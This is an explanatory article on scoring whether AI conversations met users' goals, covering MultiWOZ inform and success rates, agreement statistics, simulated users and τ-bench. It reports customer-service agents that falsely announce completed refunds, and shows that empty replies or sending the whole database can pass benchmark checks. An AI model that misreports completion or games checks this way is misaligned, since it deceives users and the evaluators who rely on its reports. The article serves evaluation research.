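# Judging whether a conversation met a goal the user never wrote down

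## What is being scored, and who can judge it

People who build or study conversational assistants such as ChatGPT often want to know what share of conversations gave users what they came for. This requires labelling each conversation a success or a failure. Users seldom begin by listing everything a good result has to satisfy. They leave out conditions that seem obvious to them or that they have not yet noticed, so whoever scores the conversation has to decide what the user wanted before judging whether the user got it.

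An invented case shows the difficulty. A user pastes a cover letter into a chat and asks the assistant to shorten it. After three rounds of revision, the user ends with "thanks, that's fine". The letter is now 320 words, but the application form allows only 300, a limit the user never mentioned.

The conversation succeeded if the user wanted a shorter letter, but failed by 20 words if the user wanted a letter that the form would accept. Someone could also read the goal as getting an interview, in which case nobody can label the conversation on the day it ends. Each verdict is correct for its reading of the goal, and there is no way to tell from the transcript which reading is right. A reader might suspect a word limit, since limits are a common reason for cutting a letter, but couldn't work out from the transcript that the limit was 300.

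### Goals, success and satisfaction

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the international standard for usability, defines a "goal" as an "intended outcome" and uses "task" for the activities a person undertakes to reach it. In a conversation, the goal is the result the user wants, including conditions the user may never mention. Shortening the letter is therefore a task, and the goal is a letter that fits the form. An unstated goal is a goal, or part of one, that the user never put into words and that a scorer has to infer, such as meeting the form's 300-word limit.

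Researchers can avoid having to infer the user's goal by writing it themselves. Before the conversation starts, they give this assigned goal to a person or to a simulated user, a program (now usually a language model) that plays the user's part. If the instructions had said "get this letter under 300 words", the 320-word letter would clearly fail. The inform and success rates of the older dialogue datasets are based on assigned goals.

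A conversation succeeds if the user's goal has been met by the end of it. Success depends on what the user ended up with, so calling the cover-letter conversation a failure doesn't blame the assistant, which could have learned of the limit only by asking. Satisfaction is how content the user was with the conversation, whether or not it met the goal. The user with the 320-word letter was satisfied, although the conversation failed. ISO makes much the same distinction between effectiveness, which is how accurately and completely people achieve their goals, and satisfaction, which covers their physical, cognitive and emotional responses.

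Satisfying conversations often fail to meet the user's goal in at least one setting where researchers could measure both. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used a benchmark of airline and retail customer service in which simulated customers talk to an AI agent. Software then checks, mostly by inspecting a database, whether the agent did what the customer needed. Three people read 150 of the transcripts without knowing the results and rated how satisfying each conversation was. Of the conversations they rated satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a high rating didn't help predict the outcome. The raters were outsiders and the customers were simulated, so this is better evidence of how service seems to a reader than of how real customers feel. But *GAUGE* also reports a similar gap in mathematics tutoring, where 38.7% of the conversations that people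 rated 8 or more out of 10 had ended in a wrong answer.

A user's satisfaction rating also depends on when they give it. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for a user, simulated users rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 when the agent reported back and again after checking the result. On failed tasks that called for an action, the average fell from 3.55 to 2.39. The cover-letter user's satisfaction would probably also fall when they pasted the letter into the form.

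The mismatch also occurs in the other direction. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) paired a check of task completion with a score for whether the assistant had met each simulated user's needs, including how the user had asked for help. Among 4,594 conversations that passed the task check and also had a needs score, 43.8% left at least one need partly or wholly unmet. Tutoring was one source of this gap. A student who asks for a hint but gets a full demonstration may still reach the correct answer, but loses the chance to do the reasoning. Whether that is a failure again depends on the goal. If the goal included attempting the problem, a correct answer does not meet it, and the task check tested only part of it.

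### Four sources of a label

A success label can come from an outcome check, the user, an annotator or an LLM judge. An outcome check compares the result with a requirement, such as a length of 300 words. It isn't affected by how polite the conversation was, but it covers only the requirements that someone wrote down. The user knows the goal, including its unstated parts, but may not yet know whether the result meets it. An annotator labels a conversation that someone else had. They can read the whole exchange, but they have to guess what the user left out and usually cannot find out what happened afterwards. An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to label or score a conversation. It works from the same transcript and lacks the same information, but it can process far more conversations.

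The four disagree about the cover letter. The letter fails the word count, if somebody entered the limit. The user's own label (a judgement of goal, success or satisfaction by the person who had the conversation) would be "success" at the sign-off and "failure" a few minutes later. An annotator or an LLM judge who takes "thanks, that's fine" at face value will record a success.

An outcome check can be trusted when its requirement is right, but the requirement can be wrong. Some of the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* asked the agent only for a draft, or asked to review the work before anything went out. The agent stopped as requested, and 62% of these users judged the task done when it reported back. Once they saw that nothing on the website had changed, their satisfaction dropped to 1.86. An agent that had followed instructions therefore counted as having failed to act when it was scored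 against the original task.

Judges who have only the transcript risk the opposite error of believing what it says. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that announced a completed refund or return when the database held no record of one. Five language models, each under five different prompts, tried to tell these conversations from real successes. None scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Transcripts containing phrases that announced completion scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for "completed", whether or not the task had been done. The misleading words in the cover-letter case are harder to discount because they come from the user, who believes them, rather than from the agent.

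Judges probably do better with more evidence. Bodhwani and colleagues had two language model judges score conversations. The first received the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions, and was told to prioritize resolution of the task and adherence to company policy. The second saw only the chat and rated it as a shopper would. In a pool where 40.2% of conversations had failed, failures made up 20.0% of the conversations the first judge accepted and 32.7% of those the second accepted. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference to access to evidence, but the judges were also answering different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access. Advani's judges did poorly even with a good deal of evidence, though their task was harder because every failure in that comparison sounded like a success.

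Some researchers have tried to do without a judge and count behaviour in usage logs. In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues (2027) look back on eight years of placing voice assistants in the homes of older adults. They first took frequent use as a sign of success, but interviews and a closer reading of the logs showed that frequent use could also reflect problems. Some of the heaviest users were repeating commands that had failed, and in a study of medication reminders about 38% of interactions came from misunderstandings. The participants themselves talked about relief, companionship, trust and independence. Similarly, three rounds of revision on a cover letter could mean that the user was polishing a good draft or that the assistant kept missing the point.

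### Agreement, and agreement by chance

When no outcome check is available, researchers commonly ask two or more judges to label the same conversations and report how often they agree. This agreement measures the labels' reliability. Validity is how well the labels match what they are meant to measure, such as whether the user's real goal was met. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for validity because, if judges contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. They add that good agreement "cannot ensure validity", because two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

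Reliability is itself easy to overstate. Suppose two annotators label 100 conversations. Each calls 90 of them successful, and they agree on 84.

| | B: success | B: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: success** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **A: failure** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Agreement of 84% looks respectable. But two people who handed out "success" at random nine times in ten would both say "success" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the conversations and both say "failure" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and so would agree 82% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. With Aₒ for the observed agreement and Aₑ for the agreement expected by chance,

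κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is how far the annotators' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. Here kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. If each annotator had called half the conversations successful, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 84% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.68.

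Raw agreement is therefore misleading when success rates are high, as they are for many assistants. A and B each found ten failures, but only two were the same, as the bottom right cell of the table shows. Anyone who wanted to read the failed conversations and fix the cause would get largely different sets from A and B. Their matching success rates of 90% are not reassuring either, because the two people labelling at random would also report 90%.

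Researchers disagree about whether kappa should be so low when one category dominates. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether the unit of randomisation was an individual or a community. Nearly all were individual. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, but kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues regard this as a defect in the statistic and recommend Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement cannot exceed one half. On their data, AC1 was 0.88. It would be about 0.80 for the 100 conversations above, so the same labels could be rated nearly worthless or good depending on the statistic. Artstein and Poesio defend the low figure. They argue that reliability implies an ability to tell the categories apart, and that when one category dominates, the test is whether annotators agree on the rare one. Their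 argument seems the better one for success labels, because failure is the rare category and finding failures is much of the reason for labelling. Reporting the full table along with the coefficient lets readers see how well annotators agreed on failures.

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and can treat a disagreement between "successful" and "partly successful" as smaller than one between "successful" and "failed". How high these figures should be is a matter of convention, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice "little more than a black art". Many researchers who annotate language data look for 0.8 and draw tentative conclusions from 0.67 upwards, while medical researchers often accept lower values.

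Agreement on real labels of task completion can fall well short of either mark. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) each labelled the same 300 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, as completed, partially completed or not completed. Excluding non-English conversations, they agreed on 62%. Their label totals imply chance agreement of about 49%, which gives a kappa of 0.25. The sample deliberately over-represented conversations that a language model had marked as incomplete, so raw agreement would probably be higher on ordinary traffic. In 51 of the 97 disagreements, the more lenient annotator chose "completed" and the other chose "not completed". Most of those conversations contained no concrete task. In one, for example, a user typed "Hi" and the chatbot asked what it could do. Both annotators understood the exchange but disagreed about whether it contained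 a goal to meet.

### When the judges agree and are wrong

Better instructions could tell annotators how to handle "Hi" and raise the kappa, but they would not help with the cover letter. Ten careful annotators could see from that transcript that the user asked for a shorter letter, got one and was content. They could all mark it a success and still be wrong about the form.

The three raters who scored satisfaction for Bodhwani and colleagues agreed well, with an alpha of 0.79, but their ratings had no useful relation to whether the customer's task was done. The ratings may be a sound measure of how satisfying the conversations seemed, but they are not valid as a success rate.

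In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three LLM judges and three human annotators scored how comprehensive a piece of legal reasoning was. The models agreed with one another more than the humans did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly, at 0.16 to 0.33, with the average human score. Some of that weakness must come from the annotators' disagreement, which makes their average a poor standard. Even so, the models' agreement with one another could not show that they were measuring the same thing as the humans.

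The direct test of validity is to ask the person whose goal it was. Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues (2013) did this for web searches in *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments*. When outside assessors judged whether a search depended on the date, their average kappa was 0.48 with each other and 0.14 with the people who had typed the queries.

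## Scoring against a goal written in advance: inform and success rates

Verberne's outside assessors had to guess what other people's searches were for. Researchers who build systems for booking hotels and trains have long avoided that guess by assigning goals in advance. Their most widely used dataset, *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018), contains typed conversations between tourists and an information clerk in Cambridge, England. In 2026, researchers still report its two scores, the inform rate and the success rate. These are about as close as the field has come to scoring a conversation by rule, but different versions of the rule can give the same conversations very different scores.

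### Building the dialogues and their goals

The MultiWOZ database covers seven domains: restaurants, hotels, attractions, trains, taxis, hospitals and police. Each domain has attributes called slots. Informable slots are attributes the user can use to narrow a search, such as a hotel's area or price range. Requestable slots are details the user can ask for about a particular entry, such as its phone number. Software generated each goal by randomly choosing domains, constraints and requests, sometimes adding a booking, and a template turned the goal into written instructions.

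In one sample goal from the paper, a tourist is looking for a four-star hotel in the centre with free wifi. The tourist must book it for three people for five nights from Monday and get the reference number. The tourist also wants a moderately priced Australasian restaurant in the same area, or a British one if there is none, and must book a table for the same group at 18:30 on the same day and get another reference number.

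A crowd worker playing the tourist saw the instructions a little at a time and typed messages to a second worker, who played the clerk. The clerk entered the tourist's constraints in a web form that searched the database, then wrote a reply based on the results. Researchers call this a Wizard-of-Oz set-up because a hidden person does the machine's job. The form also kept a turn-by-turn record of what the tourist had asked for so far, called the belief state, so nobody had to reconstruct it later.

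1,249 workers produced 10,438 dialogues, of which 7,032 involve more than one domain. Budzianowski and colleagues set aside 1,000 for development and 1,000 for testing. These two sets contain only "fully successful dialogues", while some of the others stopped before the tourist had finished the task. This makes the two sets useful for checking the scoring rule.

Several workers contributed to a single MultiWOZ dialogue, each reading the earlier turns before adding to it. Often no one person held the goal throughout, and none of the workers needed a hotel themselves. The cover-letter user in the previous section had a word limit in mind that the transcript didn't show, but a MultiWOZ tourist has no such private condition because the written instructions are the whole goal.

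### Where the two rates came from

The definition of success is older than the dataset. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, trained a telephone-style system that recommended Cambridge restaurants. They counted a dialogue as successful if the system provided everything the user asked about a restaurant that met the user's constraints, such as the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north. They acknowledged that "success" is somewhat ambiguous for a dialogue, and chose a definition that judges the system's performance.

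*A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016) splits this definition into two measures. The entity matching rate is the share of dialogues in which the restaurant selected at the end fits the assigned task. The success rate is the share in which the restaurant fits and the system has also answered all the user's requests for information about it. One version of the system, which had no component for keeping track of requests, ended with a suitable restaurant in 89.7% of dialogues but succeeded in only 30.6%, because it often failed to give details the user had asked for, such as the address.

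Budzianowski and colleagues used the same two measures for MultiWOZ. Their inform rate measures whether the system "has provided an appropriate entity", where an entity is a database entry such as a particular hotel or train. The success rate measures whether the system then gave all the attributes the user requested. Both were harder to achieve across MultiWOZ's several domains than in Wen and colleagues' restaurant dialogues. Even with a correct record of the user's constraints in both cases, their baseline system scored 99.6% on inform and 73.8% on success with the restaurant dialogues, but 71.3% and 61.0% with MultiWOZ.

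### The scoring procedure

Most researchers compute the two rates from recorded dialogues, without anyone talking to the system. The details vary by implementation, but the usual procedure is as follows.

1. Take a dialogue from the test set. At each point where the clerk replied, give the system the conversation so far and collect the reply it would have made. The tourist's turns stay as the workers wrote them.
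2. Work with replies in which placeholders stand for specific values, so that a hotel's name becomes a marker meaning "hotel name". This step is called delexicalisation.
3. For each domain in the goal, find where the system offered an entity. Use the constraints recorded at that point to look up which entity it was offering, and check it against the constraints in the written goal.
4. Pass the dialogue on inform if every domain passes. One wrong entity fails the whole dialogue.
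5. If the dialogue has passed inform, check whether the replies contain a placeholder for every detail the goal requested. If they do, pass it on success.
6. Report the percentage of test dialogues that passed each check.

In symbols, let eₖ be the entity offered in domain k, and Cₖ the set of database entries that satisfy the goal's constraints there. Let Rₖ be the details the goal requests, and Pₖ the details the system provided. Then

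inform = 1 if eₖ ∈ Cₖ for every domain k, and 0 otherwise

success = 1 if inform = 1 and Rₖ ⊆ Pₖ for every domain k, and 0 otherwise

A system's success rate can therefore never be higher than its inform rate. The difference between the two is the share of dialogues in which the system found everything but left out a requested detail.

In MultiWOZ dialogue PMUL1266, the user wants a train to Birmingham and then asks about Queens' College, a Cambridge attraction. The goal has two domains, train and attraction, and the dialogue passes inform if the system offers a suitable entity in each. If the system offered a train to a different city, the dialogue would fail inform, and therefore success, even if the system handled the college correctly. If it offered the right train and college but omitted even one of the details requested in the goal, the dialogue would pass inform but fail success.

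The two checks cover the hotel-and-restaurant goal's four constraints on the hotel, three constraints on the restaurant and two requests for a reference number. They don't cover the number of people (three), the length of the stay (five nights), the Monday arrival or the 18:30 table. A system that found the right hotel, booked it for two people instead of three and supplied a reference number would still pass both checks.

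The placeholders cause a smaller omission. A system gets credit for providing a phone number if its reply contains the marker for one, and software later fills in the actual number from the database. This is sensible for testing the choice of reply. But a system that writes out phone numbers itself, as a language model might, could make one up, and checking only for the marker would not catch it.

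### Thirteen systems and one script

By 2021 many research groups had published inform and success rates on MultiWOZ, often in the same table as other groups' figures. A re-evaluation that year rescored thirteen of these systems with one script, under conditions as equal as possible. Seven were end-to-end systems, which had to work out the user's constraints from the conversation. The other six were policy-optimization systems, which were given the constraints and only had to decide how to reply.

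Rescoring lowered the inform rate of DAMD, an end-to-end system, from the published 76.3% to 57.9%, and that of UBAR, a later one, from 95.7% to 83.4%. These drops, 18.4 and 12.3 points, differ too much for readers to correct old results by subtracting a constant. According to the re-evaluation, the scores the groups had reported were not directly comparable.

It blamed inconsistent preprocessing, metrics that nobody had fully specified, and a rigid database. Each gives an implementer a choice that the written goal doesn't settle. For example, Wen and colleagues had checked the entity selected at the end of the dialogue, but "provided an appropriate entity" could also cover a suitable hotel that the system mentioned and later replaced with an unsuitable one. An implementer must also decide whose constraints to use in the database search. If the script uses the annotated constraints, a system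 that mistook "north" for "south" may get credit for a restaurant it would never have found. Preprocessing determines which words become placeholders, and a placeholder with the wrong domain label can turn a correct hotel offer into a restaurant offer. A database that accepts only exact wording can miss an entry that fits.

The re-evaluation also scored the clerks' own replies, which got 93.7% on inform and 90.9% on success. Budzianowski and colleagues had selected these human dialogues because they were fully successful, so a perfect scorer should pass all of them, but about 9% failed. Some of those may be real failures that the selection missed, and others may come from faulty annotations or from the script. A system that scores 91% on success matches the people it learned from, and scoring a few points higher does not show that it serves tourists better than they did.

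Another problem is that 174 of the 1,000 goals in the test set also occur in the training or validation data. That data could therefore include a complete, successful conversation about the same hotel, train and requests. The label for such a test dialogue may be correct, but it is weak evidence that the system could handle a new goal.

### Two evaluators and the same conversations

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models*, had already found that a single choice about evaluation could make a large difference. While comparing their system, ARDM, with earlier ones, they noticed that groups were using different versions of the evaluator. They ran the versions published with MultiWOZ and with a system called LaRL on the same material. The two make different assumptions about the train domain.

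| Replies scored | MultiWOZ evaluator: inform | MultiWOZ evaluator: success | LaRL evaluator: inform | LaRL evaluator: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerks | 75.7% | 67.9% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| Human clerks, cleaned data | 82.4% | 78.9% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| MultiWOZ baseline system | 71.3% | 61.0% | 82.5% | 72.9% |

The human clerks' success rate is 67.9% with one evaluator and 82.3% with the other. Using the second evaluator on cleaned data raises it to 96.5%. The conversations and goals were the same in all three cases.

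The choice of evaluator also distorts comparisons between systems. As Wu and colleagues point out, the LaRL paper used its own evaluator for LaRL but reported the baseline's scores from a different one. LaRL's success rate was 79.2% and the baseline's was 61.0%, an apparent lead of 18.2 points. When both systems are scored with the LaRL evaluator, the lead is 6.3 points.

Wu and colleagues read the code, talked to the teams behind both papers and judged LaRL's evaluator the more reasonable. The human scores support that judgment, since dialogues chosen for being successful ought to pass. But an evaluator that passed everything would give the human clerks 100%. Because the test set was chosen to exclude failures, the human dialogues can't show whether an evaluator is too lenient. To test that, someone would need to run the evaluator on dialogues known to have failed and count how many it passed.

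To check for errors in the other direction, Wu and colleagues randomly drew 30 of their system's replies that had scored zero on both measures, and judged that 19 of them (63.3%) were not really mistakes. In one, the tourist asked about a restaurant and the system asked what food the tourist preferred, whereas the human clerk had named a restaurant. The question was a reasonable way to narrow the choice, but the tourist in a recorded dialogue cannot answer it, and the next recorded turn responds to the clerk's reply instead. Of the remaining 11 replies, six asked for information the tourist had already given, three ignored a request, and two concerned the wrong domain because of mislabelled placeholders.

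Thirty replies are a small sample, and the people who built the system decided which ones counted as mistakes. Still, penalising clarifying questions is a serious flaw in a scorer meant to judge unstated goals, because an assistant would find out about those goals by asking. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting the system talk to a simulated user who can answer.

### The same metrics in 2025 and 2026

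Inform and success rates are still in use, though the scores of older systems such as DAMD and LaRL are now of historical interest. *DarwinTOD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a system that revises its own conversational strategies after each dialogue. In the main experiments, as in the older work, the user's next turn comes from the dataset. The best version, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scores 99.1% on inform and 96.2% on success with the original MultiWOZ data, and 96.5% and 90.1% with version 2.2, a later release with corrected annotations.

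These figures are near or above the 93.7% and 90.9% that the human clerks scored in the 2021 re-evaluation. If the scripts were equivalent, the metric could detect almost no further improvement. But the scripts may well differ, in which case the comparison with the clerks means little. Either way, the last few points are poor evidence of progress.

The main results table in *DarwinTOD* also reprints older scores. It lists UBAR's inform rate as 95.7% under version 2.1 and 83.4% under version 2.2, with the second figure taken from the 2021 re-evaluation. A reader could easily attribute the drop to the new version of the data, but the scoring changed too. Even the order of systems can depend on the column. For example, MinTL has a higher success rate than SOLOIST on the original data (74.9% to 72.9%) but a lower one under version 2.2 (65.4% to 72.4%).

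Zhang and colleagues and *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) combine the two rates with BLEU, which measures how closely a reply's wording overlaps with the human clerk's:

combined score = (inform + success) / 2 + BLEU

In the combined score, wording close to the reference responses can make up for unmet goals. In the *DarwinTOD* comparison, AutoTOD has higher inform and success rates than PPTOD on the original data (91.7% and 84.4%, against 89.2% and 79.4%). But its combined score is lower (98.5 against 102.9) because its BLEU score is 10.4 against PPTOD's 18.6. The two rates are therefore a better measure of how many users got what they asked for.

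Other recent work changes what has to be true for a conversation to pass, in ways that matter more than the names of the metrics suggest:

- *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) keeps inform and success and adds a third rate for bookings.
- *clem:todd* (2025), a framework for comparing dialogue systems built on language models, reports inform for the 1,000 test tasks and leaves success out.
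- *TRACER* (2026), which tries to predict failures before a dialogue ends, requires at least one confirmed booking in the hotel, restaurant and train domains. In the others, the system's final record of the user's constraints has to satisfy the goal.
- *MAC* (2025), a study of systems that ask clarifying questions, has GPT-4o judge whether the final response meets every requirement in the written goal, including booking conditions such as the number of people.

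These definitions give different results for the hotel booked for two people instead of three. The conversation meets the original definition of success, because the hotel fits and the tourist has a reference number. It also seems to meet the *TRACER* condition, since the system confirmed a booking. It should fail in *MAC* if the judge notices the wrong number of people. If the system instead booked correctly but never gave the tourist the reference number, the conversation would fail the original test but could still meet the *TRACER* condition. Although all of these papers start from MultiWOZ goals, a reader who saw only "success rate" in an abstract couldn't tell which of these conversations had passed.

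A language model judge covers more of the goal, but it reintroduces some of the uncertainty that the written goal removed. Advani's judges did poorly even with the full task specification. Because both the system and the judge vary between runs, *MAC* reports the average and the best of five runs. The average is the better estimate of expected performance, since the best result is partly luck.

Some researchers use the goals without the recorded conversations. *Lost with a Map* (2026) has a simulated user pursue 1,000 test goals, separate from the 1,000 used for development, and scores the results with an evaluator from the public dialogue toolkit ConvLab-3. The simulated user can answer the system's questions, but the result also depends on how well it performs its role.

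### When people don't follow the goal

A written goal specifies which conditions count, which the cover letter left open. Two scorers of a MultiWOZ dialogue can't disagree about whether the tourist wanted wifi. They may disagree about when an offer counts, whether the booking matters and how to handle trains, but they can settle those questions by using the same published script. The 2021 re-evaluation released a script for that purpose, but nothing similar is available for the 300-word limit.

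Scoring against a written goal depends on people pursuing the goal they are given, and they often don't. Su and colleagues hired workers to talk to their restaurant system and found that at least 20% of the time the workers failed to follow the assigned goal exactly. The workers had no real need for a restaurant and little reason to be careful. If a worker is told to find a cheap restaurant in the north and get its phone number, but forgets to ask for the number, the dialogue fails by the written goal even though the system did everything the worker asked.

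Su and colleagues dealt with this by also asking the workers whether they had achieved the goal, and training the system only on dialogues where the worker's answer matched the goal-based label. They needed about 850 dialogues to get 500 they could use, so they discarded roughly four in ten. This is a reasonable way to get clean training data, but it would be a bad way to estimate a success rate, because the discarded dialogues are the ones whose outcome is in doubt, and the rate among the rest could be higher or lower than the true one.

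For MultiWOZ, Budzianowski and colleagues asked the workers who later labelled the dialogues to report any in which the tourist had strayed from the task. They then ran further tests of whether the information in the dialogues matched the goals. Because of these checks, the recorded conversations follow their instructions more closely than those in a live trial would, and they are tidier than the conversations of people who forget things or change their minds.

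Success rates also differ in live trials. In Wen and colleagues' tests on recorded dialogues, the best version of their system succeeded 83.8% of the time. When paid users carried out tasks with that version, they reported success in 98% of 245 dialogues. A live user can repeat a question that the system missed, which would raise the true success rate. Paid users may also be easily satisfied or fail to check the restaurant against every constraint. The two percentages aren't enough to determine how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

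Su and colleagues wanted their system to learn from real users, who have no assigned goal to check against, so they trained neural networks to predict success from the dialogue alone. The training labels came from simulated users, whose goals were known. After training on 18,000 dialogues, the networks matched the goal-based label in more than 93% of new simulated conversations. But to make the labels learnable, Su and colleagues relied on the simulated users having told the system about every part of their goal.

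## Giving a hidden goal to a simulated user and checking the outcome

Researchers can have a simulated user hold back some conditions of its goal until the system asks, just as the cover-letter user might have mentioned the 300-word limit if the assistant had asked what the letter was for. Recorded dialogues can't test whether a system's questions would bring out these conditions, because the user's next turn stays the same whatever the system asks.

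### Answers to another clerk's questions

In an example from *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022), a system asks where a taxi should pick the user up, but the recorded reply is "I want to arrive by 12:45." The system then has to continue a conversation that no longer makes sense, and the scorer counts any resulting failure against the system.

To avoid this mismatch, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to play the MultiWOZ tourist. The model starts with the written goal, crosses off each part as the conversation covers it, and writes its next message from what remains. They scored three systems with the recorded tourist's messages and again with the simulated tourist.

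| System | Success, recorded tourist | Success, simulated tourist |
|---|---|---|
| MTTOD | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| UBAR | 82.8% | 92.0% |
| PPTOD | 79.9% | 86.2% |

MTTOD's inform rate hardly changed (94.3% to 94.0%), so its gain came from supplying more of the details tourists requested. UBAR overtook MTTOD by only one point, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that the systems barely differ.

The higher figures may not be more accurate, because a simulated tourist can be too easy to serve. Cheng and colleagues later trained MTTOD and the simulated tourist together, rewarding both when a dialogue succeeded. The success rate reached 97.1%, but the system began to produce replies such as "Cote is cb21uf", which gives little more than a restaurant's name and postcode. The 97.1% partly measures how well the two models had adapted to each other during training.

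Moving to a simulated user can also mean changing the scoring script. In *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022) scored recorded dialogues with the standard MultiWOZ scripts. They found that these scripts no longer applied to live dialogues, so they used a different one to calculate inform and success. Any difference between their two sets of results could therefore come from the user, the script or both.

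### A hidden instruction and a database check

The best-known current design comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, one language model plays a customer by following a written instruction that the agent under test can't see. The agent is another language model, with a policy document and software tools for reading and changing the company's database. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with how a correct agent would have left it. For some tasks, the program also searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, and the agent has to pass both checks.

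In one shop task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The model playing her is instructed to raise both requests together. If only one is possible, Mei prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief".

The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to tell Mei she can't have both and work out that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The expected database contains a single change, a return request for the bottle with the refund going to her credit card, and the agent's messages must contain both "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that exchanged the furniture instead would leave Mei $12.40 worse off and would fail. Apart from the two required figures, the agent's wording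 doesn't affect the result, and neither does the number of turns.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this check. The shop's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a return. An agent that skipped this step but returned the right item would still pass.

Comparing databases works only if the instruction leads to exactly one correct result. If the instruction omits the payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose a different one in each run, and a correct agent would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote each instruction until they found no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with one agent and examined the tasks it rarely or never passed.

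Later versions keep the hidden instruction but change what the user can do. In *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), customers of a telephone company have their own tools. The agent might ask a customer to turn off airplane mode, and the model playing the customer calls a function that does this on a simulated phone. The final check is whether the phone has service. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, released τ³-bench, which adds spoken conversations, tasks that require searching a large collection of company documents, and corrections to the older tasks.

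Leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, shop and telephone tasks, according to Sierra. The newer banking tasks are harder. The top three models on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page are Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These tasks also test whether an agent can find the right rule among many documents, so an agent may score low even if it found out what the customer wanted.

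### Succeeding every time

Both the customer's and the agent's messages vary from run to run, so an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure called pass^k (read "pass hat k") for this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If researchers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

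C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula gives the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With k = 1 it is the ordinary success rate.

Suppose two agents each attempt two tasks four times.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 75% | 58% | 50% |
| Agent B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% | 0% |

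Four runs contain six possible pairs. For agent A, both runs succeed in all six pairs on the first task and in one of six on the second, so its average pass^2 is 58%. For agent B, both runs succeed in three of the six pairs on each task, so its pass^2 is 50%. The agents have the same success rate, but A is reliable on one task and B on neither.

Programmers often use a more lenient measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits code, where someone can test several versions and keep one that works, but a customer who wants a refund usually gets only one attempt.

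### Wrong answers in the key, and agents that do nothing

The expected database is a human judgement about what the customer wanted and what the policy allows, and it can be wrong. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. Anyone reading an airline score therefore needs to know which version of the tasks produced it. Yao and colleagues had found a smaller problem in the shop tasks. They read 40 failed conversations and traced four of the failures to typing errors or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then corrected.

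A correct answer key can still be too easy to match. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the answer key is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returns empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes 38% of the original airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench appeared, passed only about 35% of the airline tasks.

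The search for required facts has a similar weakness. An agent can pass it by sending the customer the entire database, which will include the right number somewhere. Zhu and colleagues calculate that doing this would pass another 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the shop tasks, for totals of 40% and 9.6%.

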